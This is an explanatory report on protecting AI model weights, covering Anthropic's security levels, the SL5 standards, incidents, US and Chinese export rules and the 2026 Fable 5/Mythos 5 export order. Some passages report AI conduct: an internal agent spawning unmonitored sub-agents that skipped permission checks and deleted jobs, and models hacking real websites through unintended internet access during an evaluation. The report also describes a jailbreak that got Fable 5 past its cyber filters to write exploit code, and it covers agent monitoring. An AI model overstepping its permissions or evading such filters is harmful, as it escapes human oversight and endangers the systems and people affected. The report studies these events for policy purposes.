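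Anthropic's staff and critics also disagree about who counts as an insider. Habryka, a critic, argued on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy promised protection against corporate espionage teams, but executives at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could give such a team physical access to the machines that run Claude. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud environment, but would not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague of Clinton's answered that the policy already exempted this case because it did not promise protection against sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. He estimated that the broader reading counted 2,000 to 3,000 people as insiders, while readers would expect 50 to 100.

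The colleague doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights, but could not explain why the policy referred instead to access to "systems that process model weights". Both sides thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Even so, it matters a great deal whether the promise excludes a few dozen people or thousands, and the February 2026 report repeats the disputed definition without specifying whether partners' staff are insiders.

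AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, also make weights harder to protect because they act with the permissions of the employees who start them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that most users of its coding agent inside the company approved code changes and simple commands automatically. A second model checked a sample of the agent's actions. rud.is describes a later case from the August report, in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and none of them was under automated monitoring. Staff found out when one deleted a large number of other jobs; a copied file would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

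### What SL4 and SL5 would add

SL4 and SL5 cover the attackers that ASL-3 leaves out. At SL4, a company has to assume that a state's specialists will find flaws nobody else knows about and may recruit or pressure staff, so each barrier has to hold after others have failed. One possible barrier is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area, so that even the machine's administrators cannot read it. In February 2026, Anthropic was considering a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout model development, according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety plans. SL4 would also require much stronger protection against employees with legitimate access, through closer vetting, monitoring and division of duties.

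The most detailed public work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force. It has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, national security leaders, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains 43 controls and builds on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue of security controls. This first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because companies have to plan them years in advance.

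The Task Force's design keeps weights in "weight enclaves", each confined to a single facility. *Security Architecture*, the part of the standard that describes them, calls for a physical limit on the data that can cross an enclave's boundary. This limit should prevent theft of the weights even if the other measures fail. Data that exceeds the limit has to travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. Connections between facilities pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The buildings follow some of the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secrets, including protection against leaks through the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off.

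RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that would run trained models but not develop them. RAND's researchers would divide the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. They also want mathematical proof that the rules for exchanging data between the parts work as specified.

Physical limits have an advantage over software settings because people can misconfigure software. Mowshowitz recounts that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. The company found out only through a later review. This was a test environment, not a store of weights, but its staff had also believed it was isolated.

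### What stronger security would cost

Isolation is much harder on researchers than on customers. Customers send text and get text back, which needs only a narrow connection. Researchers bring in new data and software, change code many times a day and run experiments across large numbers of machines. On an isolated network, someone has to check everything that comes in or goes out, and staff may have to work in a secure building.

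Training is harder still if the machines are at several sites. In *Open Questions*, another part of the SL5 standard, the Task Force asks for creative ways to train a model across sites if data can move between them only on physical media. It also does not know whether AI chips that meet its hardware requirements will be available in time.

In February 2026, one idea Anthropic put forward was to build a small mock research environment, with isolated networks and a few controlled remote connections, to measure how much extreme security would reduce productivity. In May it postponed the first phase until the end of September to concentrate on more ordinary improvements. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, early discussions had by then left the company sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

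By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments and run workloads in them, but had done little on the accompanying physical security. The roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity. The company has begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and plans to run models, though not yet all its research, in isolated environments "in the near future". It has also added goals for the physical security of data centres as it builds more of its own, and aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027.

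Models already run on isolated government networks. Anthropic offers a version of Claude for national security work on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user must have a security clearance and work from an accredited network. In February 2026, Anthropic said it did not monitor how these customers used the model. Weights can therefore be well guarded even when the developer knows very little about how the model is used.

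Stricter vetting would also limit whom a laboratory can hire. If work on the best models required a US government clearance, the Canadian engineer might not be able to do her job.

RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security could require investments "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be", and judged that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. Companies need government help partly because they cannot grant security clearances or collect intelligence on foreign spies' plans, and partly because of the cost. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that important defences against advanced states remain underfunded and that governments should pay for research on them. This research would include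 secure hardware supply chains and AI chips hardened against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a chip's power use. A single laboratory has little reason to finance a safer chip that all its rivals could then buy.

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the Task Force's leaders, said it aimed to make SL5 an option for US laboratories within three years. The target is now 2028 or 2029. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If both estimates are right, models that may need protection from the strongest states will exist a year or more before that protection is available.

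### Known incidents and outside checks

Meta's model weights leaked in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. Two security failures at Anthropic in the spring of 2026 exposed material other than weights. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in late March researchers found a store of nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft blog post, that anyone could open at public web addresses.

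In April, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key for its models. With it, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acted on an outside tip and contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took customer data or weights, and the contractors did not need the weights to use the model.

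The same investigation of contractor traffic found a longer failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not block requests from contractors who rated its models' answers. According to rud.is, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged. Although the failure did not involve weight security, it went unnoticed for eleven months at a company whose own reports are the main public evidence that its weight security works. A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence of security, because a company can report only the thefts it detects.

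Anthropic said in 2025 that outside audits of its early ASL-3 security design had produced important suggestions, but it did not describe them. It also hires specialists to attack its systems and report weaknesses, and holds certifications such as SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These certifications show that an auditor has checked a company's general security practices, but they do not establish that a well-funded criminal group would fail to steal a model.

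According to rud.is, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. The exercise did not test whether outsiders could steal the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but this review will not assess "substantive outcomes". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that it did not request one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

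Outsiders can therefore verify very little. In the August report, Anthropic again listed ten controls on weights but redacted caveats about six of them, without saying which six. It has a good reason to redact them, since a public list of weaknesses would help thieves. At least 200 employees receive the full report and could object if the public version misled readers, but they are not independent of the company.

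An agreed standard would ease this conflict, because an auditor could publish whether a company had met it without revealing the company's weaknesses. IAPS recommends starting with current best practice and adding levels that can withstand attacks by states. Companies could then prove their security to customers and insurers, and governments could make meeting the standard a condition of contracts or exports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines gaps in existing standards and argues that data centres for frontier AI have to plan for hostile states and sophisticated insiders.

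The US government has started on this work. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, reviews the threats to AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. The law firm Wiley's briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) traces the draft to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST (2026) also held a workshop in July, with an agenda that included a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's standard for SL5 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing and security.

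## How have governments written export rules for model weights?

The United States wrote security standards for model weights into export law in January 2025, but never enforced them. They were part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion (the AI Diffusion Rule), which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also created an export classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, and required a licence to send weights covered by it anywhere in the world. China proposed its own controls on AI models in October 2026.

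### Which weights the US rule covered

ECCN 4E091 applied to closed weights if training the model had taken at least 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers commonly estimate the total with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

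Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the controls would not apply, though the two versions would hardly differ in ability.

This calculation assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters for each token, although a thief would still have to copy all of them. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, training it on the same 17 trillion tokens would take about 5.1 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the threshold.

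Open-weight models were exempt, as published technology generally is. The rule also exempted some closed models, following the reasoning behind foreign availability that guarding a model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI laws, BIS would not control a model trained with fewer operations than it takes to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, with capability judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A company could classify its own model or ask BIS to confirm that it was exempt.

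The test compares operations, although its purpose is to compare abilities. If matching the best published model took 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would be exempt. If developers then learned to match the published model with only 5 × 10^25, the rule, read literally, would control the same closed model, even if it was no better than the published one. The exemption would therefore have worked worst when open-weight developers became more efficient, which is also when controlling their weaker competitors would have made least sense.

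### What an operation count misses

Counting operations is practical because a developer knows roughly how many it will use before training begins, whereas Anthropic has struggled to establish whether its own models can help people make biological weapons. However, the count does not directly measure what a model can do.

The most obvious problem is that training a model of a given capability takes less computing power over time. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10^26 operations, an equally capable one would take about 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as many and far below the threshold. Meanwhile, companies with larger budgets would train more models above the threshold, including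 some that posed no special danger. BIS could have adjusted the threshold, as the US government repeatedly had to do with its earlier speed limits for exported computers.

The count also leaves out computing power used after training. A model can reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both improve its results without changing the number of operations used to train it. Distillation causes a similar problem, because the rule might have controlled a strong model's weights but not those of a copy distilled from it with little computing power.

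### Who could receive them

The licence requirement was worldwide, but BIS sorted recipients mainly by where they, or their ultimate parent companies, had their headquarters. It favoured 18 places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Applications for companies from anywhere else faced a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would normally refuse them. This applied to companies from China, and also to those from close US partners such as Poland, Israel and India.

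A licence exception allowed companies from favoured countries to receive weights without applying for a licence if they stored them securely. They could also receive and store weights in countries outside the favoured group, except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. For example, a French company could have kept controlled weights in its own data centre in Brazil. A Brazilian company would have needed a licence and could expect a refusal, even for storage in France.

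The rule would have settled some of the questions that the general regulations leave open for the Canadian engineer at the California laboratory. She could have opened the weights file at her desk, because the rule required no licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 favoured places. A Chinese colleague with the same kind of job could have opened it too, since the exemption depended on the employer's headquarters. BIS thus avoided the damage to laboratories that Rozenshtein fears from a control on weights, but it left employers to manage the risk from foreign staff.

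She would, however, have needed a licence to take an unencrypted copy to Toronto. Canada was on the favoured list, but a laptop could not meet the storage conditions. The rule did not cover her question to the model through the website. Its guidelines for approved foreign data centres expressly allowed them to offer hosted access, and would have banned this only if the United States placed equivalent limits on computers within its own borders.

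### Weights made in other countries

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. If a foreign developer trained a model on advanced chips subject to US export law, the resulting weights could be subject to it as well. The AGORA text specifies that this included fine-tuned or compressed versions of the weights.

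If a French company had trained a large enough model in France on such chips, it would have needed a US licence, or an exception, to send the weights to a customer in another country. The US would normally have refused a licence for a customer headquartered in Brazil. But the company could have published the weights for anyone to download, including users in China, without a licence, because published weights were exempt.

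Companies that rent out computing power also had duties under the rule. If a customer from outside the favoured group wanted to train a model above the threshold, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export it. BIS warned that a provider that didn't ask could end up aiding a violation. Foreign data centres approved under the rule could not train such a model for these customers without permission, but they could fine-tune an existing one if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

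These provisions made it much harder to avoid the rule by moving a training run abroad if the training still relied on chips under US jurisdiction. They would have had little effect on a model trained entirely on chips outside US control.

### How recipients had to store the weights

The storage conditions combined an existing government security standard with measures written for AI. Data centres had to meet requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline the US government uses to approve ordinary cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to certify compliance every year. Server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes.

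Weights had to be kept on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to examine every connection through which someone might reach the weights, work out how much data each one legitimately needed to carry, and prevent it from carrying more. If a connection was fast enough to leak the full weights within six months, users could have access only through a narrow interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers.

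Copying a one-terabyte model (8 trillion bits) in six months takes a connection of about half a megabit per second. Any faster connection would have needed the narrow interface. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data, which it described in May 2025 as experimental, uses the same idea, but BIS gave a figure for how long a theft should take and Anthropic has not.

Staff with unescorted access to the data centre had to pass checks. The guidelines excluded anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country, and called for further vetting of people who had worked for companies from those countries. Operators also needed a programme to detect insiders who might misuse their access.

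An export rule can attach such conditions only to weights that leave the country or otherwise require a licence. The licence exception did not require a US laboratory to meet any of these storage standards if it kept its best model in an American data centre. Since the leading US laboratories develop their models largely in the US, the rule would have protected overseas copies but left the security of the original to the company's own policy.

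### From non-enforcement to repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to comply with some provisions. Industry and several US partners and allies objected. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its officials not to enforce the policy, which it now called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

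The department announced the rescission in a press release, which left the rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, notes that the web page described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF as "initiated". The department told GAO that it had only begun repealing the rule.

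BIS sent a rule repealing parts of the framework to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 but had withdrawn it by mid-March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). By then Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO to examine whether the press release counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and GAO before they take effect and lets Congress overturn them.

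GAO decided on 12 May 2026 that the planned repeal was not yet a final action it could review. But it found that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was final and was itself a rule, because it applied to every company and suspended obligations the Diffusion Rule imposed. GAO rejected Commerce's argument that the instruction merely told the public how Commerce would use its enforcement discretion, and confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

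This left exporters subject to a licence requirement that the government had promised not to enforce. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep assessing exports of weights and chips against the rule, and noted that the government has five years to pursue a violation. GAO's decision did not force BIS to start enforcing the rule, but it increased the legal risk of a later policy change for companies that had relied on the press release.

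BIS ended the uncertainty about the current law on 19 November 2026, when it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and confirmed that it had never enforced the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule kept some of the old provisions on chips, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, but removed ECCN 4E091. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it already applies, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

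As of December 2026, the US control list therefore has no entry written for model weights. The rescission ended the worldwide licence requirement, the list of favoured countries and the storage conditions that depended on it. Another entry might cover a particular file of weights, but this is as uncertain as it was before January 2025.

### China's proposed controls

China regulates exports of know-how through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026) contains both this draft and a registration duty that took effect the same day.

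The 23 AI entries concern large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Across the draft's three fields of AI, biomedicine and solar power, the ministries would prohibit exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Among the AI entries, they would prohibit exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. An annex to the announcement defines the scope of each entry. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry says most entries have specific technical criteria. A model would have to meet those criteria before the controls applied.

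A general-purpose model may be good at finding vulnerabilities even though nobody built it for that purpose. The cyber entries could therefore cover many leading models if they are read broadly, rather than only specialised tools.

The ministry has explained more clearly which ways of selling a restricted model would count as exports. The central question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, according to its spokesperson's answer in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua.

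Suppose a Chinese developer wants to sell a restricted model to a bank in Brazil. Installing it on the bank's servers would require an export licence, because the developer would have to hand over a working copy. If the developer ran the model on its own cloud servers in Brazil, the weights would still leave China, but the developer could get an automatic licence, since the ministry considers the risk easier to control. If the bank used the model only through an app, website or programming interface, the export rules would not apply.

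The spokesperson also said the controls do not cover lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Foreign users of these versions hold the weights themselves, so the Chinese controls do not depend only on where the weights are stored. One possible reason for the exemption is that a model small enough for a phone or laptop is usually less capable than the full version, but the exemption would become harder to defend if small models improved quickly.

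### Open release under the Chinese draft

The catalogue would not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. New open-source releases would receive an automatic licence, which the ministry describes as amounting in practice to export on filing. This would suit open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. The US requires no filing, because its export rules do not apply to published weights. If China adopts the draft, filings could give the government advance notice of important releases and a chance to intervene if it later made approval less automatic.

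The ministries support open release for reasons of policy as well as trade. Their spokesperson promised further help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization and said that China wanted to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. In the same answer, the spokesperson warned that malicious-code technology could threaten critical infrastructure if terrorists or other hostile groups obtained it. China is trying to let its companies' models spread abroad while holding back a smaller set of abilities it considers dangerous.

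### The registration duty already in force

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register on a MOFCOM website before they export any of the listed technologies. The duty applies even to exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. It covers:

- transferring ownership of a technology to a foreign recipient, for instance by selling the intellectual property;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
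- a change that puts the technology's owner or controller in China under foreign ownership or control;
- other cases that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

The developer in the Brazilian example would probably have to register before installing a listed model on the bank's servers, because it would be licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. In its application, the developer would state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much the deal is worth. The announcement does not require the developer to wait for approval. The ministry says it wants to understand demand for these exports and guard against potential risks, and it cites Articles 18 and 20 of the Foreign Trade Law as authority.

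A first open-source release is harder to classify. An open licence lets people abroad use the technology, which resembles the second case on the list, but there is no particular recipient and often no price. The proposed automatic licence does not resolve this, because the catalogue it belongs to is still a draft in the announcement.

The public comment period closed on 15 November 2026. The announcement gives no date for adopting the final catalogue, so the registration duty has no fixed end date. The table compares both parts of the Chinese scheme with the US entry that BIS has removed.

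| | ECCN 4E091, United States | Draft catalogue, China | Registration duty, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | In effect from January 2025 but never enforced; removed 19 November 2026 | Proposed 16 October 2026; comments closed 15 November | In force since 16 October 2026, until the final catalogue takes effect |
| Main test | At least 10^26 training operations, with an exemption based on the best published model | Technical criteria for most entries, including some for large models and cyber technology | Technologies on the draft list |
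| Exporter's duty | Obtain a licence or qualify for an exception | Obtain a licence for restricted technology; no export of prohibited technology | Register before export |
| Publication of weights | Exempt | Exempt if already public; automatic licence for new open-source releases | Exempt if already public; unclear for a first release |
| Hosted access | Allowed | Outside the controls on large models | Not among the named cases |
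| Company's own servers abroad | Allowed in many countries with required security | Automatic licence available | No separate exemption |
| Weights made abroad | Covered if trained on specified chips under US jurisdiction | Controls transfers from China | Concerns technology in China |
| Treatment of recipients | Exception for companies from favoured countries; presumption of denial for others | No named target country; extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization | Exporter reports the recipient and destination |

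Both governments place few restrictions on hosted access, but they differ on who should be able to hold a copy of the weights. The US rule depended heavily on the nationality of the company receiving them. The Chinese draft depends more on how the buyer gets the model, and would make some exports nearly automatic while prohibiting others. A Chinese company could comply with the draft and still help a foreign customer gain a great deal from a restricted model, as long as the customer used it over the internet.

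### Controlling the chips instead

The United States has long treated using a computer remotely differently from exporting the computer itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced US chip could therefore rent time on one in a third country.

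BIS took a similar view of software. A US company was not exporting a program by letting foreigners use it on the company's server, so long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Hosted access to an AI model fits this description closely, which helps explain why rules about weights have usually not covered it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring foreigners' remote use of controlled items under export control law. For now, the bill matters mainly for chips. But if BIS put weights back on the control list, such a law could also affect hosted access, since someone who queries a model over the internet is using its weights remotely. The effect would depend largely on which uses the government chose to regulate.

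The November 2026 BIS rule instead addresses remote access by attaching a condition to the chips. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries. The parent company's nationality counts, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary. A data centre may also need a licence if it begins serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that were already serving them when BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

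"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores roughly 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The total can come from several linked data centres. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

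This threshold is much lower than the one in ECCN 4E091, so the rule covers far smaller projects than the training runs that the Diffusion Rule singled out. At 40% of their top speed for 16-bit numbers, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second and take more than ten years to reach the ECCN 4E091 threshold of 10^26 operations. BIS is also concerned about running models, which Chinese companies may do on rented chips without training anything new.

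The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips exported to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around restrictions on access to US technology.

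The new data-centre control does not require a licence to export model weights. A Chinese company that lawfully trained a model on rented chips in another country could take the weights home without breaching it. The control also does not cover an American laboratory's decision to send its own weights abroad. It can make a powerful model harder to create or run, but it does not protect a finished model from theft.

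In January 2025, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* predicted that the concerns behind the Diffusion Rule would continue to motivate Trump administration officials. The prediction has held for chips, where the administration now regulates remote use as well as shipment. The administration has not replaced the general control on weights, but BIS can still impose a licence requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

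## What happened when export law was applied to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government on future releases. No public report suggests that anyone had stolen or exported the weights. The dispute was about hosted access, so it tested whether export law applies to people who use a model without holding a copy. Rozenshtein describes the restriction as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

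### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its trusted access programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block dangerous or ambiguous cybersecurity requests and, as a safety margin, many harmless ones.

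Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past those filters. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had a series of tense calls with senior officials.

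A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees, but not permanent residents. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times (2026).

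Anthropic could not comply by blocking foreign internet addresses, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could have applied for licences, but the letter required "individually-validated" ones, which authorise particular transactions, and Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. It therefore disabled both models for every customer. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that he lost access at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

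Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, making its terms public. A week later Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government in Washington. Traders Union's *Legion LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access* reports that the order had cut off access to Anthropic's models for Legion's software developers in Canada. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The company asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports.

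Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion filed. As of December 2026, no ruling or dismissal had been reported in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. The withdrawal may have made the case moot, since the court no longer had an order to strike down. American courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the government could easily repeat what it did.

### How the models came back

Commerce restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's engagement with the government had made significant progress, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He ended the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he told Anthropic that neither model needed a licence any longer, according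 to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

| From | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | None | None |
| 26 June | None | Organisations on Commerce's list, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | A set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

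For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which was designed for the public. This makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, because a short list of vetted organisations is easier to supervise than the public. Even after 30 June, when the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5 back.

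The law firm Steptoe describes the return as conditional. Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and tell them about misuse. The company presents these as commitments, and lists four:

- government evaluators get early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- Anthropic notifies the government of significant jailbreaks and shares its threat reports before publishing them;
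- Anthropic provides staff and computing power for joint research;
- Anthropic works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation.

It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the new safeguards.

None of the four commitments mentions protecting weights from theft. Because a licence is no longer required, the commitments are not licence conditions, and it is unclear how Commerce could enforce them directly. It could, however, send another letter. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the restrictions if circumstances changed.

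### How serious was the flaw?

Officials said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious failure. The fullest account came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI "czar". In a post on 13 June, he wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Another blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

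Officials gave different conditions for ending the order. Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the flaw. But an official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. Only the first condition, which required fixing a filter, was within Anthropic's control. The second would apply equally to any other company's model with similar abilities.

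Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and hardly mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, the company complained that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It had seen the technique reveal a few minor, already known software flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, no leading developer could release a new model.

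Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the same exploit code. The company had an interest in this result, but an outside expert gave a similar account. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, saw a copy of Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts supported defensive work and did not involve mass exploitation.

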